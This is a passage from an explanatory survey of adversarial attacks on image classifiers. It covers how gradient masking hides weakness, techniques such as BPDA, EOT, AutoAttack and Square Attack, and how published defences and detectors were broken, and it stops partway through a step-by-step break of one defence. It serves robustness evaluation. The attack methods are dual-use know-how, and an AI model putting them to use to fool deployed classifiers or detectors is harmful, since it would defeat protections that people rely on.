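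The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function on the forward pass too is simpler, but it aims the attack at a different model. In tests, this version was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

#### Random gradients

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify a picture. One resizes the picture by a random amount and adds a random border. Another, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off some of the network's units. A gradient computed for one random choice may be wrong for the next, so the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT) to average gradients over many choices. Averaging ten gradients at each step was enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning.

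#### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences run a long loop of calculations before classifying a picture. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move the picture towards more probable ones, and Defense-GAN replaces the picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce. Backpropagation through such a loop multiplies many factors together, and the resulting gradient may shrink almost to zero or become enormous.

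The attacker can get around this by searching only among pictures that the loop $g$ leaves unchanged. They write the picture as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and optimise $z$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the image generator. The attacker can also use BPDA to skip the loop on the backward pass, as in the attack on PixelDefend.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these techniques on all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers report breaking six of these completely and one partly.

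| Defence | Kind of gradient problem | Data | Budget | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
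| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | L2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.015 | 15% |

The L2 budgets are scaled by the size of the picture, so they are not comparable with the L2 distances above.

Many of the accuracies originally reported were much higher. Thermometer encoding had kept 50% accuracy in its designers' tests, PixelDefend 46% and the best input transformations over 60%. Random resizing had kept 32.8%, and its designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

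Two results need qualifying. Local intrinsic dimensionality detects adversarial examples by measuring how far an input is from its neighbours, but its designers did not intend it as a defence. Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy may depend on an imprecise search. The defence is meant to replace each input with the closest picture its generator can produce, but it finds that picture only approximately. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the pictures the generator can produce. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, but the real one alters them.

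The two defences that do not mask gradients both train on adversarial examples. Adding PixelDefend, one of the other defences, to adversarial training made the network no more robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, but this fell to 30% when it was retested. Plain adversarial training reached 47%. The combination probably did worse because its network had trained against a weak attack.

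### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking. Each would be impossible or very unlikely if the attack were working properly.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one. The iterated attack should be able to match a single step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too. Against thermometer encoding with adversarial training, transferred examples cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%.
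- Accuracy stays above 0% with an unlimited budget. The attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class, so no classifier can really withstand this.
- A larger budget does not lower accuracy. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. With cross-entropy, the accuracy of one of Mahmood and colleagues' networks rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. With the logit margin it was 0% at both.
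- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Even 100,000 random points cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so a working gradient should do better.

Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, also points to a large gap between a network's accuracy against FGSM and its accuracy against stronger attacks. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255, scored 88.5% against the same attack, higher than its 71.0% on clean pictures. PGD, which takes many small steps, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Training had produced a loss that rose steeply next to each picture and then fell again, so FGSM's single large step overshot the peak, even though nothing in the network's design blocked gradients.

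### When the checks miss it

A defence can pass most of these checks and still mask its gradients. Gomes tested Feature Scatter, a published defence with 67.5% accuracy against PGD. A black-box attack lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 67.0%, and an unlimited budget brought it to 0%. But AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, cut accuracy to 39%. The one sign of a problem in the earlier checks was that doubling the budget lowered accuracy against PGD by only 6 points, compared with 26 to 34 points for nine other published defences, and a tester who checked only whether accuracy fell would have missed it.

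*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a defence that puts a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. Only the denoiser was trained, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. Every part was differentiable. On CIFAR-10 the combination kept 88% accuracy against PGD, but a black-box attack cut this to 1% and a form of BPDA cut it to 0%. Randomness can also hide gradient masking from black-box attacks.

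They then built an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random for each query. Its classifiers had already had some adversarial training. Gradient attacks left the ensemble's accuracy at 92.4%, and adding the black-box attack lowered this only to 90.8%. But adversarial examples made for the classifiers without their denoisers reduced it to 18.2%. Comparing black-box with white-box attacks would have revealed almost nothing. The budget checks were more useful, because the accuracy of models with the denoiser fell unusually slowly as the budget grew and did not reach zero even at the maximum budget.

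Recent papers still compare transferred attacks with white-box attacks to argue against gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) does this for an object detector, on which transferred attacks had almost no effect and white-box attacks had a large one. But transfer can fail simply because two models differ, and the study included no black-box attack that queries the detector. The paper also reports that the results changed steadily as the white-box attack got stronger, which is better evidence that the gradients carried some information. It leaves a full AutoAttack test to future work.

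Another check compares the computed gradient with the measured slope of the loss. The tester moves the picture slightly forwards and backwards along a direction $v$ and checks whether

$$v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x) \approx \frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

*DRIFT* (2025) ran this check on its own defence with ten random directions per picture and found small differences, mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. The check can catch faulty gradient code, but it misses gradients that are correct at the picture and still don't help the attack, as in the network trained on FGSM examples. Random directions also make it a weak test on large images. In a 224 by 224 colour picture, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/388 of the gradient's length. The median length in this test was 1.67, so a typical slope would be only about 0.004, and a small absolute difference would be little evidence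 that the gradient is correct.

Gomes proposed measuring the degree of masking, for example by how closely the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations agree. At 8/255, their cosine similarity was 0.72 for a network trained on PGD examples, 0.48 for Feature Scatter and 0.07 for the network trained on FGSM examples. Feature Scatter stood out from the nine other published defences, which all scored 0.65 or more. But an undefended network scored 0.06, so a low score doesn't show that a defence is masking anything.

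High cosine similarity between successive gradients does not guarantee robustness either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained two small networks on pictures of clothing, using PGD examples with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At the first attack step, the average similarity was 0.76 in the first network and 0.20 in the second. Yet under attacks with a budget of 0.2, the first network's accuracy was 8.4% and the second's was 68.2%. Durgule also found that the loss rose in nearly the same way in both networks during an attack, but this is weaker evidence because those attacks had a budget of 0.1, at which the two networks had similar accuracy.

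Some recently reported kinds of masking come from training or from the attacker's own loss function. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey with a testing tool, reports that a common form of adversarial training called TRADES can mask gradients at certain batch sizes and learning rates. It also describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the attacker's loss has a much larger gradient than the others and pulls the attack in a poor direction. Remedies for missing or random gradients don't address this problem, because the gradients are neither missing nor random.

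A tester can also replace the defence with a smooth imitation on the backward pass, which should make the attack much stronger if masking is the main obstacle. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried this on defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classification. For one compression model, accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255 was 8.6% when the rebuilt pictures were less realistic and 21.2% when they were more realistic. The researchers attribute the difference to realism rather than masking. But their attacks used ten steps by default, while Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, so a longer attack might reduce both figures.

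## AutoAttack, an ensemble with no settings to tune

A tester using PGD has to choose the size of each step, the loss and the number of restarts, as well as the number of steps. The tester has usually designed the defence too. These choices can change the result greatly. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) used PGD with a budget of 8/255 to attack a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues. The network's accuracy under attack was 90.2%, because the gradients had vanished. After they divided the logits by a million, accuracy fell to 12.9% with steps of a tenth of the budget, and to 2.5% with steps of half the budget.

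Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for testing defences in 2019. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) argue that researchers who tried to follow them could still report misleading figures. They thought the field lacked a test that works on a new defence without tuning, so they built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with the same settings for every model. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

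### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD). Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout. Large steps cross the allowed region quickly but can repeatedly overshoot a peak in the loss, while small steps climb the nearest peak and may never reach a higher one. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so running PGD for longer added little.

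APGD begins with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. Each update also includes some momentum from the one before:

$$z_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

Here η is the step size and $L$ the loss. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. If a pixel rose by 4 last time and the ordinary step would now lower it by 4, the pixel falls by 2.

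The first step size is 2ε, which is enough to carry a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. APGD then reviews the step size at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and each interval after that is 3 percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6. With 100 steps, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

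- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, that means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the picture with the highest loss so far and continues from there. With ε = 8, the step size starts at 16 brightness steps and would end at one sixteenth of a brightness step if APGD halved it at every checkpoint.

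The checkpoints are set as fractions of the total number of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps explores for 220 steps before the first one. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly in longer runs but ended higher. The number of steps is therefore the only setting left to choose, and AutoAttack fixes it at 100.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

APGD still needs a loss to maximise. Cross-entropy can fail because its gradient rounds to zero, as it did with defensive distillation. It can also favour the wrong picture, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, show with two altered versions of the same image:

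| Version | Probability of the correct class | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Correct |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first version, although only the second fools the network. In the first version, the probability lost by the correct class is spread over several other classes, and none of them has a higher probability than the correct class.

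The logit margin compares the correct class with its strongest rival, so it avoids this mistake. But it still grows and shrinks with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme scaling could in principle make its gradients useless too. They therefore divided the margin by another gap between logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

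where $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. For the logits (5, 3, 1), with the first class correct, the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives (300 − 500)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit makes no difference either. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once another class wins. For example, it is +0.5 for the logits (3, 5, 1).

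To aim at a target class $t$, the attack maximises

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because the target's logit may be the third-largest. With the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and the third class as the target, the original loss would be (1 − 5)/(5 − 1), which stays at −1 and has no gradient. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator makes the loss −4/4.5, or −0.89, and it can then rise as the target's logit rises. This version needs at least four classes, so it would not work on a ballot reader that only distinguishes filled bubbles from blank ones.

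Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. The table shows the average robust accuracy, which is lower for stronger attacks. The fixed-step column gives results for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD with a fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
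| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to one based on logits lowered the average by 4 to 5 points, while the automatic step size lowered it by only 1 or 2. APGD's main advantage is that nobody has to find the right step size for each network. With the DLR loss, APGD beat all six versions of PGD tested on 35 of the 43 networks. Where it lost, the best version of PGD mostly used steps of 2ε, which are so large that PGD becomes a kind of random search.

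The DLR loss is only slightly better than the logit margin on average, but it fails less badly. On one network, attacking with the margin left accuracy 21 points higher than attacking with DLR, while the margin never beat DLR by more than 5 points.

Trying several target classes strengthened the attack further. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture, and any wrong label counts as a success. For 35 of 36 networks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack reduced accuracy more than the untargeted DLR attack did, by up to 12.5 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five.

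### FAB and Square Attack

Both versions of APGD try to maximise a loss within a fixed limit on perturbation size, so they may fail on the same images. Croce and Hein therefore added two existing attacks that work differently.

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, is their own minimum-distance attack from 2019. It treats the network as linear around the current picture and estimates how far away each decision boundary is. For the L∞ distance, the estimate for class $l$ is

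$$d_l = \frac{|z_l(x)-z_y(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_l(x)-\nabla_x z_y(x)\|_1}$$

where the bottom line adds up the absolute values of the difference between the two gradients. Suppose "panda" leads "gibbon" by 2 and "bear" by 4, and the sums are 20 for gibbon and 80 for bear. The gibbon boundary is then about 0.1 away and the bear boundary only 0.05, although the bear's logit is further behind. FAB uses this estimate in a loop:

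1. Pick the nearest boundary.
2. Find the closest points on it to the current picture and to the original picture.
3. Move to a mixture of these two points, or slightly beyond it. The second point keeps the search from drifting away from the original.
4. If the label has changed, record the distance and move a tenth of the way back towards the original. Then repeat.

Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both parts of the fraction by 100, so the scale cancels out. FAB also has no step size. It reduced the accuracy of the network by Pang and colleagues to 0.3% without anyone rescaling the logits. In Croce and Hein's wider tests with L∞ changes, FAB did slightly better than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on Restricted ImageNet, so it is useful mainly because it can succeed where PGD fails.

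Finding the nearest boundary requires a gradient for every class, which takes too much computation on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a version that moves toward the boundary with one target class at a time, again for nine target classes.

FAB still needs informative gradients. Square Attack doesn't use gradients at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for a black-box attacker who can see the score of each class. For L∞ changes, it works as follows:

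1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour value by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε at random.
3. Keep the new picture if it reduces the lead of the correct class. Otherwise go back to the previous picture.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

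With AutoAttack's settings, the first squares on a CIFAR-10 picture are 29 pixels wide, almost as wide as the picture, and the last are 4 pixels wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images through small square filters and are especially sensitive to square changes.

Square Attack is much stronger than testing 100,000 random points, as in the earlier checks for gradient masking, because it builds on every improvement instead of choosing each point independently. It only compares scores, so it still works when the network's output isn't smooth or the gradients round to zero. When gradients are informative, though, ignoring them is a disadvantage. On one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the 2020 tests, Square Attack left accuracy at 66.6%, compared with 59.5% for APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

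### Combining the four attacks

AutoAttack's standard version uses these settings:

| Attack | Runs per image | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | Gradient of the loss |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 steps | Gradient of the loss |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 steps | Logits and their gradients |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | Class scores only |

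An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 6 out of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 8. The network's accuracy is 40% under the first attack and 50% under the second, but 20% when they are combined, because only images 9 and 10 withstand both. Reporting the lower of the two separate accuracies would give 40%, so the tester has to combine the results image by image.

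Running all four attacks usually gained little, because one of them alone found nearly all the adversarial examples. But on one CIFAR-10 network in the 2020 tests, the best single attack left 29.1% of images correctly classified, and all four together left 26.9%.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. Each network always gives the same answer to the same picture. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than their designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, whose accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the published results. Its designers had tested it using a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

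The smallest differences should not count for much, because some published figures covered only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks whose weights they could not get. But neither problem could plausibly explain drops of 30 points.

Two CIFAR-10 networks, one by Atzmon and colleagues and the other by Xiao and colleagues, show why the attacks need to differ. The network by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the strongest units in each layer, so its output jumps whenever a small change to the picture alters which units those are. Both networks were tested with a budget of 0.031.

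| Test | Atzmon and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four attacks | 40.22% | 18.50% |
| Published accuracy under attack | 43.17% | 52.4% |

On the first network, nearly all the cross-entropy gradients were zero, so a tester who used only that loss would have reported almost perfect robustness. The other three attacks agreed much more closely. Atzmon and colleagues did not rely on that loss alone, and their figure was only 3 points too high.

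On the second network, FAB did not fool a single image that the network had classified correctly. Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy, and the three gradient-based attacks together added only about 2 points to it. The resulting estimate of 18.5% accuracy under attack was still too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

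APGD with the targeted DLR loss was the most dependable of the four attacks across all 49 networks. Alone, it lowered accuracy below the published figure on 45 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the strongest attack, while each of the others was at least 58 points behind on some network. But Square Attack lowered accuracy below the published figure on all nine MNIST networks, where it was usually the strongest.

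One of those MNIST networks came with a certificate, which gives a rare chance to check how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the network so that they could prove its robustness, and their proof covered 93.32% of the test images at a budget of 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. FAB alone would have left 96.84%. A network trained for certification may be easier to test than most, however.

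Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues fell only from a published 47.0% to 44.0%. Several newer defences had been reported as more robust than this network but proved less so, which changed the ranking of the defences.

### Defences that make random choices

A defence that makes random choices can give different answers to the same picture, so one success does not settle the matter. Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack in three ways for these defences:

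- APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, as in expectation over transformation, and uses the untargeted losses.
- Square Attack keeps a change only if it improves the average score over 20 queries, and it stops after 1,000 rounds to save time.
- FAB drops out, because it looks for pictures right on the decision boundary, where the next random choice can easily restore the correct label.

They then classified each altered picture five times and averaged the results. Cross-entropy was the better loss for APGD here, although it had been less reliable on ordinary networks. Maximising it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class even after the label has changed, which makes the mistake more likely to persist when the random choice is different.

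AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published figure in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. The accuracy of a defence by Yang and colleagues, combined with adversarial training, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. But the nine tests covered only three papers, and six of the tests were on versions of a single classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues, at two budgets. For that classifier, Croce and Hein had to estimate the published accuracies from figures at other budgets. The results show that the randomised version can be useful, but they are much narrower evidence than the results for the 49 ordinary networks.

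### What it costs to run

With the standard settings, testing an image that withstands all four attacks takes about 9,700 passes through the network, compared with 40 for PGD with 20 steps. Each step of APGD takes one forward and one backward pass, each step of FAB takes three passes in total, and each query of Square Attack takes one. AutoAttack stops testing an image once an attack succeeds, so the most robust networks require the most computation.

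Some researchers therefore cut the test down. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses only 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images, runs 40 steps instead of 100 and leaves out FAB. The paper argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed within a few steps and that FAB adds little on the networks it studies. The 2020 results give some support for leaving out FAB, which was the strongest single attack on only five of the 49 networks. The paper tests all its networks the same way, so comparisons between them are reasonably fair. But its figures are not directly comparable with those from the full test, because the weaker attack can overstate robustness and the smaller sample can move a result by almost 2 points either way.

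A test that takes less compute than AutoAttack may be enough for broad comparisons. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, including robustness, fairness and size. They measured robustness with FGSM and PGD, and reported that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. They were comparing types of model, so errors on individual networks mattered less.

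The error in measuring one particular defence's robustness can be large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a fast form of adversarial training. With a budget of 8/255, its CIFAR-10 network kept 51.31% accuracy against 50-step PGD, but only 42.43% against AutoAttack. This 9-point gap is larger than the improvement many defence papers report. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains the standard tool for RobustBench, a public ranking of defences.

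### Letting a program choose the attacks

Croce and Hein chose the four attacks by hand, and later researchers tried to automate the choice. In 2021 Mao and colleagues used an evolutionary search to build chains of attacks, in which each attack starts from the picture the previous one produced. Their method, Composite Adversarial Attack, worked best when it built a separate chain for each defence.

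Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a simpler method, called AutoAE, in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*. It runs a pool of attacks on a training network and builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack that fools the most new images per step. If attack A fools 40 images in 100 steps and attack B fools 45 in 150, AutoAE adds A first, because A fools 0.4 images per step and B only 0.3. If B would then fool 20 new images in its 150 steps and attack C would fool 15 in 50, AutoAE adds C next, because C fools 0.3 new images per step and B only 0.13.

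Adding an attack helps less when the ensemble already contains others, because they already fool some of the same images. Using this fact, Liu and colleagues proved that AutoAE's ensemble fools at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible ensemble from the same pool with the same number of steps. This guarantee is loose, since AutoAE's ensemble might fool only 32% of the images when the best one fools half. It also applies only to the network and images used to build the ensemble.

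AutoAE did better in practice than its guarantee. It built one ensemble for L∞ and one for L2, each on a single adversarially trained network and with at most 1,000 steps in total. Liu and colleagues ran both on 45 leading defences from RobustBench. The ensembles matched or beat both AutoAttack and the evolutionary method on 44, and on 29 they gave a lower accuracy than any earlier attack had. Most of the improvements were tiny, such as a drop from 66.56% to 66.53%, though one network's accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%. So for most of these defences, AutoAttack was already close to the best result that other attacks could find.

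In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, doesn't show how close its result is to the worst case, and cannot trade accuracy for speed. They also select attacks by gain per pass, but use minimum-distance attacks, which give results for every budget at once. A tester can stop after 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They built their ensembles on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, using AttackBench's optimality measure, where 100% means matching the smallest distance found for every image.

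With 12,000 passes, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 defences for L∞ changes, 12 for L2 and all 13 for L1. For L∞, the new ensemble's average score was 99.6% and AutoAttack's was 99.2%, so there was little left to gain. For L2, the averages were 99.6% and 97.1%, and even the 4,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at a single budget.

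The comparison somewhat favours the new ensembles. The best distances came from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's results between the ten budgets they tested.

AutoAE and the newer ensembles also choose only from gradient-based attacks, so neither pool contains Square Attack or anything like it. This probably made little difference for the defences they were tested on, since most of those use adversarial training and have informative gradients. But on a network like the one by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack found most of the adversarial examples, robustness could appear much higher with these ensembles than with AutoAttack.

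## Attacks designed for one particular defence

AutoAttack is public and its settings are fixed, so a researcher can keep adjusting a defence, deliberately or not, until all four attacks fail. Someone who tries twenty designs and keeps the one that scores best against AutoAttack may have found the most robust design, or only the one against which those four attacks work worst. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a published defence that passed its output through the function log(exp(y)). In exact arithmetic this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. Attacks succeeded once the function was removed.

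Square Attack doesn't need gradients, but Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that gradient-free attacks fail most often on models that make random choices. A defence that both spoils the gradients and makes random choices could therefore stop every attack in the ensemble. Boytsov and colleagues' randomised ensemble of models came close, largely withstanding both gradient and black-box attacks.

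A stronger test is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the particular defence. The tester reads the code, works out why existing attacks fail, and changes the attack accordingly.

### Ten detectors

By 2017, defences that tried to classify adversarial examples correctly kept failing, and some researchers tried to detect and reject the examples instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They used their L2 attack to play three kinds of attacker:

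- An attacker who is unaware of the detector attacks the classifier alone.
- An attacker with full knowledge attacks the classifier and the detector together.
- An attacker who knows the method but not the trained detector builds a copy from other data, attacks the copy and relies on transfer.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten when they had full knowledge of the detectors. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

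To attack a classifier and a detector at once, the attacker needs a single loss that covers both. Suppose the detector outputs a number $D(x)$ that is positive when it thinks the picture is adversarial. Carlini and Wagner added an imaginary extra class called "adversarial" and gave it the logit

$$Z_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_j(x)$$

If the classifier's logits are (5, 3, 1) and $D$ is 0.2, the extra logit is 6, so the enlarged classifier labels the picture "adversarial". If $D$ is −0.2, the extra logit is 4, so it labels the picture "panda". The attacker can run the ordinary L2 attack on the enlarged classifier to look for a picture for which the "gibbon" logit is higher than all the others, including "adversarial".

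A detector by Gong and colleagues caught 98% of the altered digits from the unaware attacker. The full-knowledge attack evaded it every time, and the average L2 distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Attackers without the trained weights could do almost as well. Against a similar defence by Grosse and colleagues, transferred examples succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended network, and the changes were 4% larger.

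The extra class did not work against every detector. Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that switches off random units in the network and rejects a picture if the predictions vary too much. It caught 60% of the examples made with the extra-class loss. That loss depended on probabilities instead of logits, so no constant $c$ worked well. Carlini and Wagner had to write another loss to break the detector, which would have looked fairly good if they had stopped after one adaptive attack.

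Some detectors worked because of a quirk in the data. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial MNIST digits differ statistically from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the borders of the images, which are almost always black until an attack changes them slightly. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

### The 2019 guidelines

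The guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 place adaptive attacks at the centre of any test. They see no justification for testing a defence only against an attacker who is unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner had included that attacker only to show how weak some detectors were, and they later regretted not making this explicit. Besides the checks for gradient masking, the main rules are:

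- State the threat model precisely enough that an experiment could prove the claim wrong. A defence may keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out from the model's answers. Fresh random noise for every query qualifies. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtraction.
- Attack the whole defence from input to output, with a loss that suits it.
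- Use attacks that differ. Running both PGD and the iterated form of FGSM, for example, adds little.
- Check that the attack has converged. Doubling the number of steps should not make it more successful.
- Try a new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken, or on a model built to be weak, to make sure that the attack works.
- If a defence combines several parts, remove them in turn to see what each contributes.
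- Report accuracy on unaltered pictures, and publish the code and the trained weights.

The last rule saves a lot of work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the nine ICLR defences they tested than attacking them.

The guidelines also apply to attackers. If a defence claims to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that uses larger changes may be informative, but it does not break the defence.

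Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the list mechanically. They call its items neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could pass every check, and the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, which were among the strongest defences at the time, did not pass them all.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Few designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr and colleagues. To see whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Twelve of the thirteen design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

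Tramèr and colleagues' result shows that a defence can fail even though its designers tried an adaptive attack. Often the designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and none needed a new technique. The researchers picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general.

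#### Averaging out a jagged loss

One of the thirteen was the design by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the strongest units in each layer. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training. The break went as follows:

1. Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and noticed that it tested transferred examples but no attack that queries the defended model directly. The gradient attacks had also used only 20 to 40 steps.
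2. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.
3. They plotted the loss very close to a clean picture. It stayed flat, jumped to a new level after a tiny change, and stayed flat again. A gradient describes only the small plateau where the tester computes it.
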